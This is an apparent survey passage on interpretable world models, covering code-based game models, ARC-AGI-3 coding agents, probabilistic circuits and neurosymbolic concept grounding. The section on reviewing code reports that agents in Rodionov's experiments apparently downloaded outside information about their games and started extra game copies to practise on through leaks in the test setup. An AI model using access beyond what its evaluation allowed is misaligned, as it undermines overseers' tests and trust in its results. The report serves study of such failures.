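Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, built OneLife to learn a more complicated game from a single run, without rewards or goals. The game is a version of Crafter, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. A language model explores and then writes laws for the changes it observed. Each law has a precondition and an effect. One of the published examples amounts to this:

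```
if:    the action is "make stone pickaxe",
       and the player has at least 1 wood and 1 stone
then:  wood − 1, stone − 1, stone pickaxes + 1
```

Anyone can follow this law, and someone who knows Crafter can see that it omits a requirement that the player be near a table. A reader who didn't know the game would have no reason to suspect the omission. Other laws contradict each other. One predicts that skeletons move at random and another predicts that they stay still. As in PoE-World, learned weights determine how much each law counts.

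Khan and colleagues tested whether OneLife could pick the true next state out of 7 to 11 candidates, the rest of which were impossible. It ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random guessing and 10.8% for the same laws with weights set by PoE-World's method. It did better than the PoE-World weighting in 16 of 23 scenarios. OneLife also identified the better of two plans in each of three planning tests, some of which involved more than 30 steps. The laws therefore captured enough of the game to compare some plans, but the model usually ranked an impossible state above the true one.

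The laws are readable largely because the designers supplied the variables. They rewrote Crafter so that its complete state appears as labelled entries, such as the amount of wood in the player's inventory. PoE-World received a list of objects from a detector, which the researchers had to correct by hand for each game. The newer system in *Mind-Studio* (2026), which writes Atari models as small game programs, also starts from extracted objects. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* limits its claims to settings where people can write down the state and rules, and leaves worlds made of pixels to learned models.

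*Code World Model* (2026) proposes visual worlds in which a coding agent maintains a program that controls what happens, and a learned video model turns the program's state into realistic pictures. A person could read in the code that a door is open, but would have to watch the video to check that it looks open.

### Programs that pass every test

Language models can write very accurate simulators of games with known rules. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) paired such programs with a standard search method. In games where players can see everything, the resulting agent played about as well as one that searched with the true rules, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its moves directly. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote a program that predicted every tested transition correctly. An agent using that program beat the language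 model by 29 games to 1 at Connect Four.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is harder because its games come without instructions. An agent has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Two months later, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reported a mean score of 58% on the 25 public games with GPT-5.5. The agent wrote a Python model of each game, tested it against everything it had seen, and regularly simplified it.

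In a follow-up, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, separated these ingredients. One version of the agent only had to keep a description of the game in words, although it could still run short scripts. The others also had to maintain a program. The scores reward finishing levels in few actions compared with people, and the last row comes from later versions of the agents:

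| Language model and effort setting | Words only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59 | 51 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96 | – | – | 99 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both versions completed all 183 levels. The version with the tested program scored slightly higher but used more than three times as much computing, by Rodionov's measure. A developer who cared only about performance might well leave the program out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a private set of games, with a standard set-up that lets a model carry forward its own notes. By December, Faisal (2026) had reported a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *ARC Prize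 2026*, though with a special set-up.

Simplification, in which the agent tries to replace special cases with shared rules, is the component that most resembles an effort to help human readers. In these games, it raised the score in three of the four settings where Rodionov tested it separately. It lowered the score in the weakest setting, perhaps because the agent was simplifying a model that was still wrong.

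To pass the tests, the program had to reproduce every cell of every recorded 64-by-64 screen. If the agent couldn't explain some visual detail, it could add an exception by hand, which triggered a warning. A human reader could use these warnings to find the parts that the agent didn't understand. But passing the tests shows only that the program matches screens already recorded. In one game, the version with a tested program scored 5, apparently because it had settled on a wrong idea, while the words-only version scored 91.

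Unlike DreamCoder's programs, these also have names, but the names are still guesses. Rodionov cites an analysis of 160 records of play in which some agents wrongly applied ideas from familiar games. A name taken from the wrong game would make the code easier to read but less accurate.

People who can read an agent's program may still not learn why the agent acted. In WorldCoder, a planner uses the program to choose actions, so a reader can trace a choice back to the code. In Rodionov's experiments, nothing forced the agent to act on its program. The agent could write one model, reason differently in its own neural network, and send its moves straight to the game.

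### Reviewing thousands of lines

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes code as an appealing world model because people can inspect, replay and verify it separately from the language model. A computer can replay the code, but inspecting it takes human time. At a minute a line, PoE-World's 4,000 lines would take about 67 hours to read. The reader would also need to know how the experts interact. Three hundred experts form 44,850 pairs, and checking them at a minute each would take more than four working months.

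Evidence that people find mistakes in machine-written models comes mainly from the researchers who built or compared them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues noticed WorldCoder's imaginary gun, and Grand and colleagues caught AutoDoc's wrong descriptions. These researchers were experts who knew the right answer and were reading short pieces of code. The experiments on these systems otherwise measured predictions, solved tasks and game scores, so they don't show how many mistakes an outsider would miss. In a study by Slack and colleagues, people who worked through small models by hand became less accurate as the number of operations grew, which suggests that they may struggle with programs of this size.

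Rodionov's work gives an example of how easily people overlook problems in their own code. Early versions of the test software were meant to hide each game's identity from the agent. Later audits found that the game's real name was still visible in the list of running programs and that web search was switched on. By then, one agent appeared to have downloaded outside information about its game, and another seemed to have started a second copy of a game to practise on. Rodionov was able to trace what had happened afterwards from the saved records.

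A program can be easier to review if its parts are separate. OneLife's laws each affect only a few variables, so someone who wants to know how skeletons move can read the laws about skeleton positions and ignore those about crafting. If ten laws affect a variable, there are only 45 pairs to compare. This works for a single step, but over a plan of 30 steps, a skeleton's position can affect the player's health, which affects whether the player survives to craft anything, so the reader has to consider the other laws too.

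## Does tractable inference make a model easier to read?

A person who has read every rule in a program still has to work out what the rules imply together, and this may be hard for a computer too. Finding the probability of a single variable in a probabilistic model is #P-hard in general, as Leland and Choi note in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025). This means the task is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle, and known methods can take exponentially longer as the model grows.

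Probabilistic circuits avoid this by restricting how the parts of a model can combine. Their inference is tractable, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the circuit. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, defines a circuit as a network with three kinds of node:

- **Input nodes** give the probability of a value of one variable, or of a few.
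- **Product nodes** multiply the numbers they receive.
- **Sum nodes** take a weighted average of the numbers they receive.

Adnan Darwiche was compiling Bayesian networks into circuits of this kind by 2003. In *Sum-Product Networks* (2012), Poon and Domingos proposed ways to learn such circuits from data.

### Tea and coffee

Suppose A means that a customer buys tea and B means that the customer buys coffee. A small circuit has one sum node above two products:

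| | Weight | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Product 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

To find the probability that a customer buys both, a computer works from the inputs up to the sum:

P(A and B) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.136

To find the probability of tea alone, it replaces the inputs for coffee with 1 and makes another pass:

P(A) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.58

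Dividing the first answer by the second gives the probability that a tea buyer also buys coffee, about 0.23. The probability that any customer buys coffee is 0.40. Within each product, tea and coffee are independent, so the link between them comes entirely from the sum.

### Which questions have exact answers

Different restrictions on a circuit make different questions easy:

| Property | Rule | What a computer can work out exactly |
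|---|---|---|
| Smoothness and decomposability | All inputs to a sum cover the same variables, and the inputs to a product have none in common | The probability of any values, with or without evidence; averages and covariances |
| Determinism, added to these | In any complete case, at most one input to each sum is above zero | The most probable complete case |
| Structured decomposability, added to smoothness | Products that cover the same variables always divide them in the same way | The result of multiplying two matching circuits together |

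Decomposability made the second pass above simple. Ignoring coffee means summing over its possible values. Coffee appears in only one factor of each product, so the computer can do this sum at the input, where the probabilities add up to 1.

The tea circuit isn't deterministic, because both products give every case some probability. Without determinism, following the largest term at each sum can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose a sum has one input with weight 0.4 in which A is certain, and two with weight 0.3 each in which A is impossible. Following the largest term gives A, but A has a probability of only 0.4.

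A well-chosen circuit can be very compact. The lawn model with thirty possible causes of wet grass has a table of more than a billion rows, but a deterministic circuit needs only 31 products below its main sum. One covers mornings when nothing wetted the grass. Each of the others covers mornings when a particular cause occurred and no earlier cause on the list did. Using this circuit, a computer can find the exact probability of rain given wet grass almost instantly.

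However, Peharz points out that some distributions with a compact graph need an exponentially large circuit. *Probabilistic Neural Circuits* (2024) loosens the restrictions on circuits to get closer to the flexibility of neural networks, but decomposability is necessary for computing these probabilities efficiently.

### What exact answers are good for

Exact inference helps people check a model. A lender's circuit could give the chance of approval for applicants over sixty whose income is unknown, without anyone guessing their income. If the answer looks wrong, the fault must be in the model or the data. By contrast, the active-inference agent that was certain about the sprinkler had a correct model but went wrong because of a shortcut in its inference.

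Circuits can also help explain other systems. A counterfactual explanation for a rejected applicant describes a change that would have led to approval. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) uses a circuit to look for changes that are also probable, which should help avoid impossible advice, such as telling a 20-year-old to get thirty years' work experience.

These are benefits of having a machine that can answer questions about the model. A person who wants to read the model itself has a different problem, because every sum node is an unnamed latent variable whose value is the choice of input. In the tea circuit, this variable divides customers into two types. It is tempting to call them tea drinkers and coffee drinkers, but another circuit gives the same probabilities, apart from rounding:

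| | Weight | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.234 |
| Product 2 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.629 |

Here the latent variable only records whether the customer bought tea. The shop's sales records could never show which circuit is right, so they can't show whether there are really two types of customer.

The second circuit is deterministic, so a complete record of a purchase determines which product node applies. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) describes the paths through deterministic circuits as interpretable for a similar reason. A reader can tell which path a case took, but the rule that divides the cases could still involve hundreds of variables.

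### Drawing the nodes and rewriting them as rules

Each node in a circuit covers a known set of observed variables, which gives it a kind of label that nodes in an ordinary neural network lack. In an image model, this label shows which pixels the node describes. Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito (2016) used these labels in *Visualizing and understanding Sum-Product Networks* to draw what individual nodes had learned. For each node, they found the approximately most probable values of its pixels and coloured all the other pixels red.

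Nodes that covered a small or medium-sized part of the image often had recognisable shapes, such as blobs and pieces of outline. When nodes covered nearly the whole image, readers could learn little from the set of pixels. The researchers chose the nodes at random, which makes the result more convincing, but they drew only nine from each of three size ranges. Their largest network for 16-by-8-pixel images of letters had 12,269 sum and product nodes.

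Those nodes held useful information whether or not people could name them. A simple classifier identified about 90% of the letters from the nodes' values, compared with 76% from the raw pixels.

Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, tried to explain these models without referring to their latent variables. Their algorithm, ExSPN, sends each training case down its most probable path, so each product node collects a set of cases. It then trains a small decision tree to recognise those cases from their observed variables. The result is a list of rules, each stating that certain variables are independent under certain conditions.

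A network learned from data on plants produced 342 rules with an average of 9.6 conditions each. The researchers then removed rules that applied to few cases or whose conditions identified the cases poorly, which left 23 rules with an average of 6.2 conditions. The same filtering cut the rules for a dataset on abalone, a kind of shellfish, from 194 to 4. The short lists are much easier to read, but they leave out most of what the network learned.

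Karanam and colleagues also tested ExSPN on data from networks whose structure they knew. In one, either a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and ten of the twelve extracted rules were correct. Both wrong rules stated that burglary and earthquake are independent once someone knows whether the alarm rang. In fact, when it has rung, learning that there was a burglary makes an earthquake less likely, so a reader who trusted the rules would misunderstand how the causes interact. In a study of pregnancy data, a clinician confirmed the independencies at the top of the tree, but he was one of the paper's authors.

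Another approach is to build a more readable view into the model from the start. *Sum–product graphical models* (Desana and Schnörr, 2019) combines the high-level view of a graphical model with the fast inference of a sum-product network.

### Circuits with hundreds of millions of edges

Recent circuits are far too large to draw node by node. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) presented PyJuice, software that runs circuits efficiently on graphics processors. The speed tests included a circuit with 2.03 billion edges, and the largest image model they trained had 405 million. A model with 174 million edges and a different structure predicted images better than that one.

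Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, replaced the dense tables of weights in sum nodes with sparser ones, which allowed them to use many more latent states. Their results were among the best for circuits, but diffusion models from 2021 and 2024 still predicted the data better. Lower scores are better in every row:

| Test | Circuit | Diffusion model |
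|---|---|---|
| Text, bits per character | 1.57 | 1.47 or less |
| Text, perplexity per token | 190 | 40 or less |
| 32-by-32 images, bits per colour value | 4.62 | 3.72 |
| 64-by-64 images, bits per colour value | 4.33 | 3.40 |

Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as roughly the number of equally likely tokens. The circuit was far behind on the token-level test but close on the character-level one. It also generated text about 200 times faster than an older diffusion model.

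The character model is a hidden Markov model, like the clone graphs that learn maps of rooms. Any hidden Markov model can be written as a circuit, so both have tractable inference. But people could draw a clone graph's 151 states as a map, while the character model has 524,288 states for each position in the text and no floor plan to compare them with. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes circuits as "simplified neural networks", and a circuit of this size is more like a neural network than like the lawn graph.

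Many of the states in a large circuit may not be worth naming. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, measured how much information the latent variables in image circuits captured about the connection between one group of pixels and the rest. A variable with 2,048 states could carry up to 11 bits of this information. On average, the trained circuits captured 3.62 bits, although the images contained at least 8.37. About twelve equally common, clearly separated states could carry 3.62 bits. The remaining capacity is lost because states overlap, occur unequally often, or record details of only one of the two groups of pixels.

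Shao and Liu also prove that if all the states start out identical, standard training methods keep them identical. The states therefore have to start out different. These initial differences are often random, so state 17 may represent something else after another training run.

### Proving that a model is easy to explain

Barceló and colleagues proposed defining interpretability by how easily a computer can answer questions about a model's decisions, in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). On their definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering such questions takes less computation, in the sense of belonging to a lower complexity class.

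Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings and 2 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant has a job and savings but no guarantor, which makes 8 points. *Hard to Explain* (2024) defines three queries that one could ask about this decision:

| Query | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | How few facts would have to change for a rejection? | One: the job or the savings |
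| Minimum sufficient reason | What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees approval? | The job and the savings |
| Count completions | If we know only about the job, how many of the four combinations of the other facts lead to approval? | Three |

A points system like this is a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. A computer can find the minimum change by sorting the facts by how much changing each would lower the score, then starting with the largest drop. This is quick even with thousands of facts. In a network with several layers, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so sorting no longer works. Trying every way to change ten of 100 facts would mean checking about 17 trillion combinations.

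Barceló and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, most of their queries are strictly easier for perceptrons than for multilayer networks. They proved the same for free binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no tests where branches can merge but no path repeats a test.

These results suggest that one way to explain a complicated classifier is to convert it into a form that makes the queries easy. Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Darwiche did this in 2018 by compiling Bayesian-network classifiers into decision diagrams that make the same decisions. The conversion can take a lot of computation, and the diagram can be much larger than the original network. *ExplAIner* (2026) presented a language in which people can write their own explanation queries.

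### Why this falls short of understanding

A complexity class describes how the work of answering a query grows as models get larger, not whether a particular model is small enough to read. A decision diagram with a million nodes belongs to the same class as one with ten. A computer might answer a query about the larger diagram in a second, but the smallest sufficient reason for the answer could contain 300 facts.

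People may also struggle with models that are easy by this definition. They struggled with the eight-input model of apartment prices, which was a weighted sum much like the lender's points system.

The rankings can also depend on details that matter little to a human reader. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) examined models that add up a separate curve for each input, and found that the computational difficulty of several queries depends on whether the inputs are continuous or discrete. For example, checking whether an input has no effect on a prediction is strictly easier with continuous inputs. But rounding the inputs to whole numbers would hardly make the curves more confusing to someone looking at them.

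Explanation queries of this kind also explain decisions in terms of inputs, so they work best when the inputs are supplied variables such as "steady job". For an image classifier, the sufficient reason would be a set of pixels. Other queries can include a circuit's latent variables, but they return probabilities rather than the variables' meanings. An auditor can calculate that customers of type 1 have a probability of exactly 0.2 of buying coffee, but still has to decide whether "tea drinkers" is a good name for them.

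## What is lost when a neural network does the perceiving or the inference?

Probabilistic circuits keep inference exact by limiting what a model can contain. Someone writing a program to draw CAPTCHAs doesn't want those limits, but without them exact inference is infeasible. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the picture, which means adding up the probabilities of every way the program could have drawn it. A string of six letters and digits has about 57 billion possibilities if capitals count separately, and the program can draw each one in many fonts, positions and distortions. Running the program at random and discarding the runs that don't match worked for the lawn example, but almost no run would reproduce a given CAPTCHA.

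A common solution is to train a neural network to guess the answer. How much of the system a person can still read depends on where the network is used and whether anything checks its guesses.

### Training a network to guess

An active-inference agent can search for a good approximate belief each time it observes something. Amortised inference replaces these searches with one network, which learns to turn any observation directly into a belief. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes this as a regression problem and credits the idea to a 2014 paper by Gershman and Goodman. Training the network takes a lot of computation, but the trained network can then produce each belief with little.

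The usual training target is the variational bound. For an observation x, latent variables z and a belief q,

log p(x) ≥ average of [log p(x, z) − log q(z)]

where q weights the average. The right side is minus the free energy. The two sides differ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the exact posterior.

*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits this difference into two parts. The approximation gap comes from restricting the beliefs that the system can hold, and the amortisation gap comes from the network's failure to find the best of those. In the wet-grass example, where the system has to treat rain and the sprinkler as independent, the beliefs compare like this:

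| Belief | Probability of sprinkler | Probability of rain | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Best belief that treats them as independent | 1 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| A network's guess | 1 | 0.1 | 1.24 |

The approximation gap is 0.38, and training would not reduce it. The amortisation gap is 0.04. The lawn model implies 0.45 for rain, but someone who reads "rain: 0.1" might think the model implies 0.1.

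In larger systems, the network's own error can be the bigger problem. A variational autoencoder has an encoder network, which turns a picture into a probability distribution over latent variables, and a decoder network, which turns latent variables back into a picture. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) compared the encoder's own error, called the amortisation gap, with the error from restricting the form of that distribution. The two were about equal on handwritten digits, but the amortisation gap was much larger on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap.

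Sometimes a larger network can't close the gap. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) gives an example with a series of observations. A network given only the current observation can't close the gap at any size, but a small network also given the previous one can. The paper also suggests checking a network's answer by running a few steps of ordinary optimisation from it to see whether it improves. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) describes hybrid methods that routinely run such steps, using the network for speed and the extra steps for accuracy.

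A network can go in three places, and each leaves something different for a person to read:

| Network's role | What it does | What stays explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | suggests values for latent variables, which the model then scores | the whole model |
| Encoder | works out the values of named variables from raw data | the names and the rules |
| Likelihood or transition rule | produces the data, or the next state, from the variables | at most the variables and arrows |

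### Guesses that the model can check

Le, Baydin and Wood trained networks to make proposals for probabilistic programs. Their method, which Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, call inference compilation, works like this:

1. Run the program many times to produce pairs of hidden values and observations.
2. Train a network to predict the hidden values from the observation.
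3. For a real observation, run the program again, but draw each hidden value from the network's suggestion.
4. Weight each run by the model's joint probability for the hidden values and the observation, divided by the probability with which the network suggested those values.

The weights correct for a bad network. Suppose a network suggests rain 80% of the time when the grass is wet. Each run with rain gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each run without it gets 0.24 / 0.2 = 1.2. In 1,000 runs, the weights of the 800 with rain add up to 200 and those of the other 200 add up to 240, so the estimated probability of rain is 200 / 440, or 0.45, which is correct. We can also measure how much sampling was wasted from how uneven the weights are. By a standard formula, these 1,000 runs are as informative as about 573 evenly weighted ones.

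*Using probabilistic programs as proposals* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2018) combines neural networks with hand-written rules of thumb in the same role, and the estimates still converge on the right answer as the number of runs grows. But with few runs, the weights can fail to reveal a serious mistake. If a network proposed rain only once in a thousand times, 100 runs would probably include no rain at all. Every weight would be the same, so the result would look perfect. The training method makes such omissions less likely. As van de Meent and colleagues explain, it minimises the KL divergence from the true posterior to the proposal, which heavily penalises a network for giving little probability to values that are probable under the posterior.

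Le and colleagues tested the method on CAPTCHAs. After training on about 16 million simulated examples, each network could solve a CAPTCHA in under a tenth of a second. On simulated images, the networks solved 93.6% of CAPTCHAs in Wikipedia's style and 91.0% in Facebook's. On real images from the two websites, they initially solved fewer than 10%. After the researchers adjusted the program's assumptions about font size and noise, the rates rose to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook.

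The weights couldn't have fixed this problem because they compare the network with the program, not with real CAPTCHAs. But the researchers could improve the program by changing its named quantities. Etalumis, a 2019 system, applied inference compilation to Sherpa, a particle-collision simulator that physicists had already written.

The Scientist AI that Bengio and co-authors propose could use the same check. If it can use its theories to score its neural network's answers, a person can detect many of the network's errors without understanding its weights.

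### When the network is the model

A variational autoencoder has no readable program to score its guesses about the latent variables, because its decoder, like its encoder, is a neural network. One can still draw the model as a graph with arrows from the latent variables to the picture, but the decoder's weights define the relationship those arrows represent.

Replacing a rule with a neural network loses little if the rule has few inputs. If a network replaced the lawn's "wet if either" rule, a person could still try all four combinations of rain and sprinkler and write the answers in a table. With thirty causes, this would be impractical.

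Unlike a hand-written renderer, a flexible decoder also leaves the meaning of the latent variables open. A standard variational autoencoder gives these variables independent standard normal priors, which rotation leaves unchanged. If one rotated the variables, as in factor analysis, and added the opposite rotation to the decoder, the model would produce exactly the same pictures from different variables.

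### Correct labels, wrong names

Many designers keep the rules explicit and use a neural network only for perception, an approach called neuro-symbolic. For example, an encoder might detect whether a picture contains a pedestrian or a red light, and a fixed rule then stops the car if it contains either. Labeling every concept is expensive, so designers often train the encoder only on the final answer, which in this example is whether to stop.

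Suppose the final answer is y = a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. An encoder that gets both concepts backwards is right about y every time:

| True a, b | True label | Encoder's a, b | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The table contains every possible case, so more examples can't help. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut, where a system follows its rules and gets the right labels from wrongly grounded concepts. If the encoder processes both inputs together, 16 ways of assigning the concepts give perfect labels, and 15 of them are wrong. The only wrong assignment left when it has to process each input separately is the reversal in the table.

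If M combinations of concepts share a label, the number of shortcuts is multiplied by M to the power M, which is ten billion for M = 10.

In the driving example, an encoder can report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, and the car will still stop. A person who asks why the car stopped will get a clear explanation about a red light that isn't there. Marconato and colleagues point out that if someone reuses the encoder in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops when the "pedestrian" variable is true wouldn't prevent this, because it wouldn't show that the variable is true when a pedestrian is there.

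This is Wentworth's argument about names in a trained system. The rule is fully traceable, and the designer chose the names and what they should mean, but training never tied the names to those meanings.

### Breaking the ties

Designers can sometimes remove shortcuts by choosing better examples. Suppose a system learns to read handwritten digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. If the examples also include 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, only the correct reading of all four digits fits every sum.

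Labelling the original two pairs with their products, 20 and 6, as well as their sums still leaves a shortcut, because swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 changes neither. Marconato and colleagues, who also suggest this labelling, miss that shortcut when they say that only the correct reading then fits. Before training, one software tool can estimate the number of shortcuts, and another can check whether the rules allow any. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, like the one between pedestrians and red lights.

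Labelling some concepts directly can also break the tie. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image for each digit. This should work well if every 4 looks roughly like the labelled one, but pedestrians vary much more. Marconato and colleagues compare ten kinds of remedy. Researchers had tested four of them, including concept labels and methods based on a few labelled examples, on a dataset of real driving scenes, and none prevented every shortcut.

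A person can also try to correct the names after training. With a few labelled images, they could see that the XOR encoder had its concepts backwards and rename them. But renaming can't help if the encoder has merged two concepts, such as pedestrians and red lights, into one variable.

If some ambiguity remains, the system could at least report it. A method called bears trains several encoders, usually five to ten are enough, that solve the task in different ways. For the car, some encoders might mistake pedestrians for red lights and others might mistake red lights for pedestrians, while all agree on green lights. Averaging their outputs then gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights, so a reader can see which concept names to distrust.

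Most single encoders can't represent this kind of uncertainty because they give each concept an independent probability. In the XOR task, when the label is 1, a suitable answer would give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. But if a and b each have an independent probability of 0.5, all four pairs get 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which contradict the label. Training therefore favours confident encoders, even when they are wrong.

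### Information that leaks through a concept

Concept bottleneck models train on labels for concepts as well as for the final answer. A network first predicts concepts such as "young" from a picture, and a simple second stage then predicts the final answer from those concepts. The concept labels remove much of the ambiguity about what to call each variable, but a correctly named variable can still carry information beyond what its name describes.

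A model might output 0.91 for "young" if a player belongs to one team and 0.97 if they belong to another. Both numbers count as "yes", so the concept looks accurate, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the teams apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model hides the name of a basketball team in "young" and uses it to predict "male". Researchers call this leakage. A person who reads that "young" contributed to the prediction would think the player's age mattered, when the model was actually using the team.

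*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four kinds of concept model, each trained once. Task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept carries about the final label, compared with the concept's true value. Inter-concept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts carry about each other.

| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
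| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The model in the last row has a near-zero leakage score because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so the low score isn't a success. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as another source of leakage, since they let the final prediction use information that no named concept contains.

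The scores also depend on how researchers estimate them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that, on synthetic data, the stability of its measure depended on the choice of classifier.

One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the second stage uses it, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the example above, 0.91 and 0.97 would both become 1, so the value would no longer indicate the team. But rounding also discards the network's confidence, and if the network sometimes predicts a concept wrongly, its errors can still pass on information.

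### A world model with named cells

In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) apply the combination of an encoder and fixed rules to whole sequences of events. They test their systems, called Concept-Grounded World Models (CGWMs), on two grid games. In Two Rooms, an agent has to step on a button to open a door, avoid lava and reach a goal. In Ice Slider, the agent slides in a straight line until it hits a rock or the edge.

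The encoder takes the pixels of one cell at a time and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every concept, such as "agent", "wall" or "lava". Two Rooms has 135 cells and six concepts, so a state consists of 810 named numbers, which a person could display as a map.

The rules have no learned parameters. One rule is that if the agent moves right and the cell to its right isn't a wall, the agent will be in that cell. Translating the rules into arithmetic allows the encoder to learn from them. For instance, "A and B" becomes A × B.

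For each run of Two Rooms, the encoder gets only three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. It gets no labels for individual cells. Its reading of the pictures has to fit the three labels and all the rules, and its reading of each picture must also match what the rules predict from the previous one.

An encoder can satisfy a rule for the wrong reason. For example, one rule is that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there is a wall to its right. The system computes "if A then B" as 1 − A + A × B, which equals 1, meaning the rule is satisfied, whenever B is 1 or A is 0. The encoder could therefore satisfy the rule by outputting that there is no agent anywhere. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats such empty solutions as a separate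 kind of shortcut.

Andreoni and colleagues prevented this by blocking the training signal to the "if" part of the rule. The agent's position then serves as evidence about the wall, and training can't remove the agent to make the rule true. They also added a term that stops the encoder from becoming too certain early in training. The table gives F1 scores for all the concepts in Two Rooms, after training on 3,200 runs:

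| System | Current picture | After 40 imagined steps |
|---|---|---|
| CGWM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CGWM without the block | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| CGWM without the early-certainty term | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| CGWM with minimum and maximum for "and" and "or" | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| NeSy-MM, an earlier neuro-symbolic model | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, a neural world model | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With only 50 training runs, CGWM still scored 0.98 on current pictures. This is strong evidence of grounding because the score comes from comparing the named variables with the game's true state. But the results without each safeguard show that the method is fragile, since rules that describe the game perfectly weren't enough without the right training technique.

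These failures are easier to detect than reasoning shortcuts. Another rule requires exactly one agent, so an encoder that reports none still breaks that rule. In Ice Slider, seven of the ten encoders trained without the early-certainty term satisfied the rules, and all seven grounded every concept perfectly. A developer could have discarded the other three by looking at their training results.

LeWM's encoder did just as well on current pictures, although its variables have no names. Andreoni and colleagues read the concepts from it with a simple probe trained on the true contents of the cells. LeWM also has to learn what happens next, and its errors build up over imagined steps. After 40 steps, its score for the agent and the door was 0.86, or 0.57 if it had trained on only 50 runs.

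### Planning with rules that somebody supplied

The difference was much larger when the systems had to plan. These are the percentages of test games that each solved:

| Test | CGWM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a button and door but no lava | 100 | 37.8 |
| Two Rooms with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9 | 7.2 |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100 | 69.1 |
| Ice Slider, fewest possible moves | 100 | 3.6 |

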